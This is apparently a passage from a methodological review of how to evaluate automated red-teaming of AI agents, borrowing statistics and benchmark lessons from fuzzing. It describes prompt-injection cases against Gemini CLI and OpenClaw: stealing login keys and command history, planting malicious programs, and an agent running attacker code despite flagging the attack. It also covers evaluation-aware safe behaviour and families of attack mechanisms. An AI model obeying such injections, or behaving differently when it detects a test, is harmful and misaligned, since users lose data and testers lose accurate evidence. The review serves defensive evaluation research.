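Counts of new vulnerabilities are also weaker evidence than they seem. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 entries in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, that 35 of the papers had claimed. Developers had fixed or acknowledged only 43% and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and the rest were not yet public.

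The review recommends running each fuzzer on each program for at least ten 24-hour campaigns, and more when the expected difference is small. Researchers should give every fuzzer the same seeds, publish those seeds, and compare a fuzzer that uses the new technique with the same fuzzer without it. They should also report the size of the difference and its uncertainty. One common measure of size, Vargha and Delaney's $\hat{A}_{12}$, is the chance that a random campaign with one method beats a random campaign with the other, counting ties as half.

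Comparing more methods raises the chance of a false positive. Five attackers form ten pairs, and if the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Schloegel and colleagues recommend first testing whether the methods differ at all, then using a procedure that corrects for the number of pairs.

### Coverage as a yardstick

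Bugs are rare, so researchers often compare fuzzers by code coverage instead of bugs found, reasoning that a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman tested this measure by running ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each combination. The campaigns produced 341,595 bug reports. Automatic sorting reduced these to 409 groups, which two engineers reduced by hand to 235 distinct bugs.

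Böhme and colleagues calculated an average correlation of 0.91 between coverage and the number of bugs found. This is weaker support for using coverage than it appears, because they used measurements taken throughout the campaigns. Total coverage and total bugs never fall during a campaign, so they would correlate strongly even if they had little to do with each other. The same would be true of the office assistant's tool-call sequences and successful attacks.

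A researcher choosing between fuzzers needs to know whether coverage and bugs found rank them in the same order. *Rank correlation* measures this from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order), with 0 meaning no relation. The correlation between the coverage and bug rankings was only 0.38 after one hour and 0.49 after a day. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one that did better on coverage did worse on bugs for roughly 10% to 20% of programs.

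Böhme and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both coverage and bugs, on at least ten programs. With only five programs, the agreement between the rankings ranged from negligible to very strong, depending on which five they picked. They found little benefit in running more than 20 campaigns per combination.

### Split-half reliability

Coverage may be a poor guide to finding bugs, or the bug rankings may be too noisy for any measure to agree with them well. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) distinguished between these explanations with *split-half reliability*, a method psychologists use to check questionnaires. It splits the test programs into two random halves, ranks the fuzzers on each half and measures how well the two rankings agree. Averaging over many splits reduces the influence of any single split.

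Suppose four attackers, A to D, each face the same 20 agent tasks. The tester splits the tasks into two halves and ranks the attackers on each by distinct failures and by coverage:

| Attacker | Failures, first half | Failures, second half | Coverage, first half | Coverage, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

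If $d$ is the difference between an attacker's two ranks and $n$ is the number of attackers, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For the two failure rankings, the squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 10, so $\rho = 1 - 60/60 = 0$. The failure ranking on one half therefore doesn't help predict the failure ranking on the other. The two coverage rankings agree well, with $\rho = 0.8$. The coverage ranking on the first half and the failure ranking on the second half have $\rho = 0.4$, so in this example coverage predicts new failures better than past failures do.

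Madadi and colleagues found this pattern in one of two fuzzing benchmarks. Google's FuzzBench identifies bugs after the campaigns. The researchers used nine of the ten fuzzers from the 2022 data, on 16 test targets. Magma contains old bugs reinserted into newer versions of programs, and the researchers ran eight fuzzers on 18 of its targets.

| Rankings compared across halves | FuzzBench | Magma |
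|---|---|---|
| Coverage and coverage | 0.843 | 0.782 |
| Bugs and bugs | 0.373 | 0.603 |
| Coverage and bugs | 0.634 | 0.613 |

On FuzzBench, coverage predicted an independent bug ranking much better than another bug ranking did, but on Magma it was no better or only trivially better. Most of Magma's programs have more bugs for the fuzzers to find, which probably makes its bug rankings less noisy.

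A standard rule of thumb is that even if coverage and bugs measured exactly the same ability, noise would limit their expected agreement to about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. That gives $\sqrt{0.843 \times 0.373} \approx 0.56$ on FuzzBench and $\sqrt{0.782 \times 0.603} \approx 0.69$ on Magma. The observed agreement is 0.63 and 0.61, respectively, so noise could account for all of the disagreement on FuzzBench and much of it on Magma. This rough calculation makes coverage look considerably better than the 2022 rankings suggested.

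A reliable measure can still be wrong. Most of these fuzzers are designed to increase code coverage, and many are variants of AFL, so the results may not apply to a tool that finds bugs in some other way.

Small benchmarks were unreliable for comparing how well fuzzers find bugs. When Madadi and colleagues ranked fuzzers by the bugs found on individual FuzzBench targets, the average agreement between the rankings from two targets was 0.07. They needed six targets to reach 0.9 agreement with the ranking on all 16 when they used coverage, and 13 when they used bugs.

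### Noise that a fixed random seed doesn't remove

Zhang, Malmain and colleagues found in *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing* that fixing the starting value of the random-number generator a fuzzer uses to choose mutations doesn't make its campaigns repeatable. Small variations in the computer's speed change how long each input takes to run. Many fuzzers favour fast inputs, so a tiny delay can change which seed they pick next, and the campaigns then diverge increasingly.

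The target can add variation of its own. AFL++ rated a program called Bloaty as completely stable, but one of Bloaty's requests to the operating system occasionally failed. The failures slightly changed which branches Bloaty took, so the fuzzer kept an input in some campaigns and discarded it in others.

Zhang, Malmain and colleagues looked at nine experiments that had compared the same versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 targets. Each experiment was meant to include 20 campaigns of each fuzzer on each target. Only one target had the same coverage ranking in all nine experiments. In one case, the second-best fuzzer dropped to ninth when researchers repeated the experiment on another day.

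They estimate that 20 campaigns are enough to detect a real difference in coverage for about 55% of fuzzer pairs. Another 30% need more than 20, but no more than the number run in the repeated experiments, which was over 100 for each fuzzer and target. The remaining 15% need even more. Many of the fuzzers share most of their code, so some of those differences may be too small to matter.

### Errors in the measuring tools

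Repeating an experiment doesn't correct a faulty measurement. *The Things That Count*, a paper by Holl, Weiß and Borgolte from a February 2026 fuzzing workshop, describes several errors in how FuzzBench measures coverage. In the database SQLite, one branch appeared to have run about 18 quintillion times. Two parts of the program had updated the same counter at once and lost a count. FuzzBench's tools calculate some branch counts by subtraction, and the result here was −1, which the computer stored as that huge positive number.

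Leftover state from earlier inputs caused another error. HarfBuzz, a text layout library, simulates occasional memory shortages during testing, and earlier inputs determine when the next one occurs. FuzzBench reruns the saved inputs in a different order from the original campaign, so it can record branches that no single input reaches alone. It also sometimes runs files that were never test inputs, because some fuzzers store their own records in the same folder.

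Holl and colleagues outline experiments to measure how much each error matters and whether any would change past rankings. They also describe work by Wolff and colleagues, who found that the starting seeds and the test programs' running time significantly affect the results of fuzzer comparisons. Wolff and colleagues recommend varying both instead of fixing one setting.

Leftover state could easily distort agent tests too. If a hostile email from one run stays in the office assistant's inbox, it may cause a leak in the next run, and the tester would attribute the leak to the wrong injection.

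### A procedure for comparing attackers

Most of these lessons carry over to a comparison between an attacker that uses internal records and one that doesn't:

1. **Change one thing.** Keep the same attacking model, instructions and mutation method. Add a control with a random version of the change, such as random seed selection or the record of an unrelated run.
2. **Choose tasks with a pilot.** Zhang, Malmain and colleagues recommend short trials to find targets that can distinguish the methods. The tester should drop tasks on which every attacker always succeeds or always fails, and leave the pilot results out of the final comparison. Böhme and colleagues also suggest keeping the tasks used to develop a method separate from those used to evaluate it.
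3. **Use the same seeds and goals.** Publish them, and repeat the comparison with another starting set.
4. **Equalise the budget.** Report runs, tokens and money, including the cost of reading records and diagnosing failures.
5. **Repeat whole campaigns.** Run at least ten per task with each version, and alternate between versions. Restore the agent's accounts and files before every run.
6. **Use one oracle for every version.** It should check what actually changed, such as whether salary data left the company, and not rely on the agent's account of what it did.
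7. **Merge duplicate failures.** Treat failures as one if the same fix would stop them, and don't sort them by the record that guided the search.
8. **Check the result across tasks.** Report the difference with its uncertainty, and test whether the same attacker wins on random halves of the tasks.

How duplicates are merged matters because automatic labels can split one bug into several or combine different bugs. A common method in fuzzing groups crashes by the function calls that led to them. Klees and colleagues found that this still counted one bug dozens of times, and that about 16% of the labels for one bug's crashes also covered crashes from another bug. In five cases, the only crash that revealed a bug in a campaign shared its label with a different bug, so automatic sorting would have hidden the discovery.

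### Making budgets equal

Comparing two attackers over equal numbers of runs is unfair if one does much more work between runs. Suppose each run of the office assistant costs \$0.20 and writing an injection costs \$0.02. An attacker that sees only the outcome can make 100 attempts for \$22. If another attacker also spends \$0.08 reading and diagnosing each run, the same money pays for only 73 attempts. Diagnosis has to make each attempt about 37% more productive for the second attacker to match the first.

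Comparing the methods over the same number of runs shows whether the record contains helpful information, and comparing them at the same total cost shows whether the record is worth using. The second result depends on the target, because the same diagnosis adds little to the cost of an hour-long run but a lot to the cost of a single reply. Prices change quickly, so the tester should report token counts as well.

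The budget should also include preparation. LoopTrap's eight probing runs and MUZZLE's study of the target before an attack are similar to the uncounted preparation time that Schloegel and colleagues criticised. Lessons that the attacker reuses are harder to account for. If an attacker spends 500 runs building a library of lessons and then uses it on 50 cases, it is fair to count ten of those runs towards each case. But a tester with only one target would have to count all 500 towards that target.

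### How many campaigns are enough

Comparing two methods requires repeating whole campaigns rather than individual runs, because the attacker builds on what it found earlier, so runs within a campaign aren't independent. If a hundred runs all derive from one lucky injection, they are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

Zhang, Malmain and colleagues give a formula for the number of campaigns each method needs. If $\delta$ is the true difference between the methods' averages and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between campaigns, the number is roughly

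$$n \approx \frac{1.80}{\left(\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) - \dfrac{1}{2}\right)^2},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. This allows a 5% chance of a false positive and a 5% chance of missing a real difference.

Suppose feedback raises the success rate against the office assistant by 10 points, and campaigns vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The tester needs about 27 campaigns with each version to detect the difference reliably, or about 95 if the standard deviation is 20 points. With ten campaigns per version, the tester could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points, even with the smaller standard deviation.

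Comparing the two versions on the same tasks can reduce these numbers, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out. If feedback made no difference, each task would be equally likely to favour either version. Ignoring ties, the chance that six independent tasks would all favour the same one is $2/2^6$, or about 3%.

This only works if the tasks are independent, and tasks within the same AgentDojo setting are not. A cautious tester might therefore treat each of the four settings as one observation, but even if all four favoured the same version, the probability of that happening by chance would be $2/2^4$, or 12.5%. Adding user tasks to these settings wouldn't change that probability.

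These requirements are demanding but achievable. VeriGrey's 582 campaigns would have been enough to compare two methods on 29 tasks with one model, running each method ten times per task. That design would cover fewer tasks and models, but it would show how much of the difference on each task was due to chance.

### How the agent studies measure up

The table applies the main parts of the procedure to five comparisons from earlier sections.

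| Comparison | Was feedback the only change? | Equal attempts? | Campaigns repeated on the same tasks? | Oracle | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGrey, with and without tool-call feedback | yes, but it removes several uses of feedback together | yes | no | code that checks the simulated accounts | goals achieved |
| SIR, with and without learning from failures | yes, but the attacker also gains new principles | yes | no | a program that checks the machine | successful cases |
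| T-MAP, with and without the tool-call graph | yes | yes | none reported | a judge model | successful archive cells, and distinct tool-call sequences |
| LoopTrap, with and without reflection | no | no | yes, 10 times | the number of steps taken | successful attacks |
| Kang and colleagues, outside critic and target as critic | yes, the critic | not stated in the main paper | not stated in the main paper | code that checks the simulated accounts | successful tasks |

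None of the five meets every requirement. VeriGrey and SIR come closest, and repeating their campaigns would be the most useful improvement. LoopTrap repeated its campaigns, but repetition can't correct for the extra attempts its full version received.

VeriGrey, SIR and T-MAP compared methods at an equal number of attempts rather than at equal cost. Their full versions had to process more text, so they probably cost more to run, and their advantage at equal cost is likely smaller than reported.

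Only T-MAP's score separates failures by how they happened, using the sequence of tool calls. T-MAP's search also uses tool-call transitions, so scoring by sequence is a milder version of FishFuzz's mistake. An attacker that learns from transitions may produce more varied sequences without finding more weaknesses that need separate fixes.

Researchers could run the split-half check on existing per-task results without rerunning any attacks. With two attackers, the check just counts how often the same one wins on both halves. With three, the rank correlation can take only four values, so a useful comparison of coverage and failures needs more attackers than most agent studies include.

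### Where agent testing differs

None of these agent studies shows that attackers with higher coverage also find more distinct failures, so higher coverage of tool calls isn't yet evidence that an attacker is better. Fuzzing researchers needed years of computing time to establish the link between coverage and failures for code. An equivalent experiment for agents might run eight attackers on 20 tasks, measure them all with the same coverage map, and use the split-half method to test whether coverage on some tasks predicts failures on others. With one 100-run campaign for each pairing of attacker and task, it would take 16,000 runs.

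There is also less reason to expect a strong link between coverage and finding failures in agents than in ordinary software. A test has to run faulty code to find an ordinary bug, but an agent can fail without doing anything its coverage map counts as new, as when the office assistant leaks a salary in a routine reply.

Agent testers also have less control over the target. The nine fuzzing experiments used identical versions of every tool, but the provider of a commercial model may change it between campaigns. A tester who runs all the campaigns without feedback before those with it could mistake the effect of a model update for an effect of feedback. Alternating the two kinds of campaign spreads such changes over both.

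Finally, an injection may work once and then almost never again, whereas many software crashes happen every time the program gets the same input. The tester should therefore rerun each successful injection, perhaps ten times, and report how often it works. These reruns should come from a separate budget, the same size for each method, so that a method that finds more failures doesn't lose search time to confirming them.

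## Are the failures different in kind, or only more numerous?

Even when a fair comparison shows that an attacker finds more failures with internal records, the extra failures may only be further examples of weaknesses that a black-box search would have exposed anyway. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that VeriGrey found attack scenarios that "could not be identified by black-box approaches". Such a claim could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

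### Three claims and the evidence for each

1. **Guided search finds the same failures sooner.** A black-box attacker would also get the office assistant to leak salaries through a bank transfer, but after 300 runs, say, instead of 100.
2. **Guided search finds failures that black-box search would practically never reach.** Perhaps the bank accepts only a format that its error message specifies. An attacker that never sees the message would almost never write an injection that produces this format.
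3. **Internal records reveal failures that an outcome check can't see.** When the mail server rejects the salary file, nothing leaves the company and the oracle records no failure, even though the assistant obeyed an outsider.

To support the claim about speed, a tester has to measure how long each search takes to find each kind of failure, and run the slower search long enough for it to find the same kinds as the faster one.

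Showing that guided search reaches failures that black-box search would almost never find requires far more black-box runs than the guided search used. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ per run, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$, which equals 5% when $p \approx 3/n$. A hundred runs without the failure therefore rule out only probabilities above about 3% per run. Showing that the probability is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without the failure.

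The claim about recognition doesn't depend on a guided search. A tester can run a black-box campaign, store the trajectories without showing them to the attacker, and examine them afterwards. Internal records can therefore help testers judge a campaign even if they don't improve the search.

### How chance imitates uniqueness

Suppose a target has ten possible failures and two equally good attackers test it. On each run, each attacker has a 1% chance of triggering each failure. After 100 runs, the probability that an attacker has found a particular failure is

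$$q = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.634.$$

The probability that the first attacker finds a given failure and the second misses it is $q(1-q) \approx 0.232$, so on average each attacker will find about 2.3 of the ten failures that the other misses. If the failures are independent, the first attacker has a 93% chance of at least one such unique failure and a 42% chance of at least three. A paper that lists only its own method's unique failures would therefore make that method look better, even if both methods were equally likely to find each failure.

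A faster attacker produces an even more misleading result:

| Chance per run, and number of runs | Found by both | Only by the first | Only by the second | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1%, 100 runs each | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 3% and 1%, 100 runs each | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3% with 100 runs, 1% with 300 runs | 9.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

With equal budgets, an attacker that is three times as fast finds 3.5 failures that the slower one misses, and the slower one finds almost none that the faster one misses. This difference disappears when the slower attacker gets three times as many runs, so it comes from speed rather than reach, meaning which failures each attacker can find at all. Extending the black-box campaign is therefore the simplest way to tell speed from reach. A tester can also run the same black-box method twice and count the failures that appear in only one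 of the two campaigns.

### Nine goals against six on Gemini CLI

VeriGrey's case study on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, is the most direct evidence for the claim about reach. The user asks the agent to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, and then run a security scan. An attacker controls the scanning tool and can put an injection in its report. Zhang and colleagues wrote five easy goals for the attacker and five hard ones, which involve files or settings outside the project's directory. They ran two campaigns of 50 runs with each method, one for the easy goals and one for the hard goals. They then repeated the study with a tool filter, which limits the agent to the tools it needs for the user's task.

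| Goal | Black-box | VeriGrey | Black-box, tool filter on | VeriGrey, tool filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: easy goals | all 5 | all 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 6: schedule a job that downloads and runs a program | no | no | no | no |
| 7: send out the user's command history | no | yes | no | no |
| 8: redirect a web address | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 9: extract private login keys | no | yes | no | no |
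| 10: attach a malicious program to a common command | no | yes | yes | no |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 3 | 5 |

Without the filter, only VeriGrey reached goals 7, 9 and 10, and the black-box search reached nothing that VeriGrey missed. If the methods were equally good, each goal that only one of them reached would be equally likely to favour either. The chance that all three would favour the same method is

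$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.25.$$

Even this assumes that the goals are independent, but the hard goals shared the same 50 runs, so time spent on one goal was not available for the others.

The result for goal 10 contradicts the claim. The black-box search reached this goal with the filter on, when attacks should have been harder, and VeriGrey did not. A single campaign therefore does not reliably show what either method can do.

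VeriGrey also used context bridging to write its injections, and the baseline didn't. In the AgentDojo ablation, context bridging mattered more than feedback. Zhang and colleagues credit it for Gemini CLI's greater compliance with VeriGrey's injections. The agent often recognised the baseline's injections as attacks and ignored them.

Feedback may have helped with goal 9. Gemini CLI's reasoning showed that VeriGrey had twice persuaded it to follow the injection, but both times it failed to extract the keys. Each attempt used a new shell command, and one eventually worked. An outcome check would have scored the failed attempts the same as refusals. But an attacker with context bridging and no tool-call record might also have succeeded by trying again, since the agent can vary its commands on its own.

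Even if feedback produced all three successes, they might not represent three kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues trace them to one weakness in Gemini CLI: its command-line tool can act outside the project's directory, though many of its other tools can't. Confining that tool to the directory would probably stop all three attacks. The black-box search achieved Goal 8, which also required editing a file outside the directory, so it had probably exposed the same weakness already. VeriGrey's three extra successes may therefore not require any additional fix.

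### Categories that rise from zero

Kang and colleagues break down their comparison of critics by category of harm. One sign that the target's own diagnosis led to new kinds of failure would be categories where the target succeeded as critic and the outside critic never did, and there are some. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate for direct misuse that leaked customers' addresses rose from 0% with the outside critic to 50% with the target as critic. On GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's SDK, the rate for one category of code injection rose from 0% to 100%.

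However, many other categories fell. Taking each combination of category, threat and target as one result, the tables for telecoms and customer relationship management contain 120 results:

| Domain and threat | Rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, direct misuse | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Telecoms, injection | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| Customer relationship management, direct misuse | 6 | 9 | 12 |
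| Customer relationship management, injection | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 47 | 31 | 42 |

Seven results rose from zero and three fell to zero. Even if the critics were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The tables are also hard to reconcile with the paper's totals. For direct misuse in customer relationship management, the paper reports a gain of 8.5 points, but the simple average of the 27 results falls by 1.6. Differences in category size or the mix of targets might explain this, but the paper doesn't give the task counts.

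Many categories evidently contain very few tasks. Three of the rises from zero in telecoms, to 10%, 10% and 11.1%, are probably one task each. In the code injection category that rose to 100%, every printed rate is either 0% or 100%, as would happen if the category had only one task. Bot attacks on GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw rose from 33.3% to 77.8%. Mao and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, list nine direct-misuse tasks of this kind, so the rise is probably from three tasks to seven. Even if no task changed in the opposite direction, four changes in one direction give a two-sided $p$ of 0.125.

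A few gains are larger. Credential takeover on GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw rose from 57.1% to 95.2%, which fits an increase from 12 to 20 of 21 tasks. But this is one of the largest gains among 120 results, and the initial rate was already well above zero.

The paper gives no usable breakdown for office workflows, where it reports its largest gain. The table printed for that domain repeats the telecoms table, including categories such as refund violations, presumably by mistake.

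These categories also describe the harm, not how the attack works. The four kinds of privacy leak that rose from zero on Gemini had already succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on GPT-5.1 with the outside critic. An attacker with an outside critic could evidently write such attacks, though not ones that worked on Gemini within the budget. The results could therefore reflect a faster search, and they don't establish that the attacker explored a wider range of attacks.

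### More successes and more variety

T-MAP's count of distinct tool-call sequences comes closer to counting mechanisms. The figures in *T-MAP* imply that the method's final archives of 64 prompts held about 37 full successes on average, compared with about 21 for ordinary evolution. Given the 21.8 and 12.8 distinct sequences mentioned earlier, both methods produced about six distinct sequences for every ten successes.

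Most of T-MAP's extra variety came with its extra successes. Keeping the same ratio still counts somewhat in its favor, since a longer list of successes usually contains more repeats. Ecologists handle this problem with *rarefaction*, a method for comparing the number of species in samples of different sizes. A tester could repeatedly draw 21 of T-MAP's 37 successes at random and count the distinct sequences. If the average were clearly above 12.8, T-MAP's successes would be more varied and not just more numerous.

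*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer picture of what determines the variety of failures. It tested systems that store facts for an agent between sessions. The failures came from misusing correct facts, for example by preferring an outdated address to the current one. The fuzzer, U-Fuzz, changes either the user's question or the stored facts, and keeps inputs that retrieve a record for the first time or retrieve a new combination of records.

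On one memory system, Graphiti, U-Fuzz found an average of 62 unique failures in 8,000 executions, while a competing method that rewarded only newly retrieved records found 30.3. The two methods retrieved almost the same share of stored records, 46% and 47%. Much as in fuzzing, retrieving a record once didn't show whether the agent used it reliably. The experiment compared whole methods, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from U-Fuzz's finer feedback.

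The choice of mutations affected which failures testing could expose. With the same budget, changing only the questions exposed 39.7 failures on Graphiti, and changing only the stored facts exposed 51.3. Meng and colleagues report that changing the facts kept exposing failures that changing the questions couldn't. This is unsurprising, because rewording a question without updating the facts can't test whether the system handles updates. The difference in which failures could be exposed is real, but it came from the mutations rather than the feedback.

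### Failures that only the record shows

The claim about recognition has the strongest support, because a single clear example is enough to show that an outcome check missed something. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) argues that a failed attack can get further than its score suggests, and measures how far an agent has moved along a known sequence of harmful tool calls. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) notes that in ordinary evaluation, too, agents make procedural errors that aren't visible in their final answers.

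One example comes from Gemini CLI. Goal 6 was to schedule a job that would repeatedly download and run a program. The agent first had to install scheduling software, but the attacker's instructions didn't mention this, so no run achieved the goal. In one run, however, the agent downloaded and ran the program without scheduling it. This counted as a failed attack under the goal's definition, even though the agent had run the attacker's code.

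T-MAP's scale shows that such cases can be common. About 42% of all prompts in its final archives fell short of full success, but only 12% of all prompts led to a refusal. In the other 30%, the agent's tool calls produced errors or completed only part of the harm. These agents weren't safe in the way a refusing agent is, and repairing the tool that caused an error could turn the attempt into a success.

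Internal feedback can also reveal a failure behind a correct answer. When Meng and colleagues can see which records a system retrieves, they count it as a failure if an outdated record ranks above its replacement, whatever the final answer. In another test, they hid this information from U-Fuzz. It still found more failures than the two simpler methods they compared it with, but it could no longer tell whether the system had retrieved the wrong record or misused the right one. They conclude that seeing what was retrieved mainly helps with diagnosis and finer guidance. The test doesn't show how many more failures U-Fuzz would have found with this information, because they didn't also run it with access under the same conditions.

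### An attack that the agent noticed

Two attacks with the same outcome can also have different causes. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, uses add-on packages called *skills*, each with a script and a written description. Zhang and colleagues took ten malicious skills from its public marketplace and used VeriGrey to rewrite each one in up to 20 runs. The original versions triggered the malicious behaviour in one case out of ten, compared with ten, nine and eight for the rewritten versions on three models. The experiment had no black-box search for comparison, so these numbers don't show what feedback added. Eight of the ten skills also shared the aim of getting the agent to install a malicious package.

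In one unusual run, VeriGrey had added a claim that a video-summarising skill needed no human intervention. OpenClaw recognised the skill's description as a likely attack but kept running commands without waiting for the user, and eventually ran the attacker's.

An outcome check would record the same successful attack if the assistant had noticed nothing, but the developer would need a different fix. Training to detect attacks would help an agent that had been fooled. OpenClaw had already detected this attack, so it needed a rule that makes it stop and ask when it suspects one. The written suspicion may not have influenced the agent's decision, but it shows that the information was available and that nothing forced the agent to act on it.

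### Safe behaviour during a test

An agent might also behave safely because it has recognised the situation as a test. For example, the office assistant's test account could list employees with placeholder names and round-number salaries. If the assistant refuses to send the file because the situation looks artificial, the oracle records a safe run, but that run may be weak evidence of what the assistant would do with real data.

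Kang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models adjust their behaviour to their role and to signs of evaluation, but they don't measure how often this happens in their own tests. Reasoning traces could help testers find runs where it does. Testers could then replace the suspicious details, repeat the same injection several times and see whether the assistant still refuses. If it starts to comply, the earlier refusals were misleading.

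A trace that doesn't mention a test is weaker evidence, because a model may respond to clues without writing about them. Some of the refusals whose traces show no suspicion are therefore worth checking in the same way. These checks improve the test even if the attacker never sees the traces.

### Counting mechanisms instead of attacks

Mao and colleagues come closest to counting kinds of failure. Their method, described earlier, counts an explanation of why an attack works only after repeated tests that could have refuted it. One such explanation is that an agent accepts a claim of ownership without proof, which would be refuted if the agent checked the claim.

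They applied this in 18 settings, combining three benchmarks, three models and two coding agents. The result was 117 confirmed explanations in eight families:

| Family | Explanations | Share of conclusive tests that refuted them |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed authorisation | 29 | 20.1% |
| Harm split across steps | 23 | 7.0% |
| Benign purpose as cover | 19 | 8.9% |
| Pretext of routine work | 17 | 11.6% |
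| Hijacking the task's goal | 12 | 12.2% |
| Forged signs of trust | 9 | 19.6% |
| Manipulated outcomes | 6 | 9.8% |
| Fictional framing | 2 | 7.7% |

The number of distinct mechanisms is probably between eight and 117. The total of 117 combines separate lists of one to 16 explanations for each setting, so similar explanations from different settings count separately. Claimed authorisation, for example, appeared in 15 of the 18 settings. The boundaries between families are also blurred. On a measure of textual similarity where identical descriptions score 1, explanations averaged 0.281 within families and 0.218 across them.

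Still, 97 of the 117 explanations led to at least one successful attack on cases the search had not used, by the counts in the paper's ablation tables. The method also keeps a list of failed ideas, with 269 entries across the settings. Many of these relied only on claims of authority or past approval and gave the agent no reason to take another step.

Mao and colleagues also wrote a patch for each of the seven families that occurred on one benchmark, then replayed that family's attacks with the patch in place. The attacks' success rate fell by 36 points on average. A stricter test would replay every family's attacks against every patch. If a patch for claimed authorisation also stopped most attacks that used forged signs of trust, developers would have good reason to treat the two families as one weakness.

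None of this shows whether internal records lead to different mechanisms. Mao and colleagues compared their method with others by success rate, but didn't sort the other methods' successes into the same families. Their method and all its ablated versions read the agents' trajectories, so there is no outcome-only version to compare them with. The model session that judges each explanation also has the hypothesis in advance, which makes confirmation more likely.

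### An experiment that could separate the claims

A decisive experiment would separately vary the record the attacker uses for selection and the record it uses for diagnosis. Each record could be one of three types: the outcome alone, the outcome with tool calls, or the outcome with tool calls and the target's reasoning. This gives nine versions of the attacker. The version that uses only outcomes for both purposes is a black-box attacker, and the version that uses outcomes with tool calls for both resembles VeriGrey.

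1. **Use one mutation method.** Every version has the same attacking model, instructions, starting injections and context bridging. Only the record in the prompt changes.
2. **Define selection in advance.** With outcomes alone, the attacker chooses randomly among failed injections. With tool calls, it favours new pairs of calls, with arguments replaced by broad categories. With reasoning, a fixed model also assigns each trace to a category, such as "doesn't mention the injection" or "calls it an attack", and the attacker favours new combinations.
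3. **Add a control with borrowed reasoning.** In a tenth version, the attacker selects by outcome alone and receives the correct tool calls for diagnosis, but with reasoning from another run. That run should have the same task, tool calls and outcome, so that the borrowed trace looks plausible.
4. **Equalise the cost.** Every campaign gets the price of 100 outcome-only attempts, or \$22 at the illustrative prices used earlier. Attackers that read longer records make fewer attempts.
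5. **Repeat the campaigns.** Run each version ten times on each of 12 tasks, preferably from 12 different environments. This takes 1,200 campaigns and costs \$26,400.
6. **Store everything.** Keep the full trajectory of every run, including those in which the attacker sees only the outcome.
7. **Label the failures blind.** Two people sort the successful attacks by the fix that would stop them, without knowing which version produced each attack or seeing the target's reasoning. They then build the fixes and replay all the attacks against each one. Failures that the same fix stops count as one mechanism.

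Some mechanisms may appear only in guided campaigns by chance, so the tester would use half of the campaigns to list mechanisms that only a guided version found, then check the list against the other half. Suppose one mechanism appears in all five of the remaining guided campaigns on a task and in none of the five outcome-only campaigns. An exact test gives a two-sided $p$ of about 0.008. This is strong evidence for a single mechanism, but a long list would require a correction for multiple comparisons.

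The outcome-only attacker would then get another 3,000 runs on that task, costing about \$660. If it found the mechanism, the guided search was only faster. If it didn't, and the guided version kept finding the mechanism within its normal budget, that would be the first good evidence for the claim about reach. The 3,000 runs should be split into many separate campaigns, because one long campaign could get stuck on a single idea.

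To test the claim about recognition, a separate group would read the stored trajectories from the outcome-only campaigns, now with the reasoning included. They would count refusals that mention a test, partial harms outside the goal's definition, and harmful attempts that ended in tool errors. Because the attacker never saw these records, the results would measure only what the records add to judging.

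Comparing the correct trace with the borrowed one would help explain any gain from diagnosis. If the attacker does better with the correct trace, that trace contains useful information about the particular failure. If both help equally, the attacker is probably benefiting from general ideas about the task, which a tester could provide without access to the target's reasoning during the campaign.
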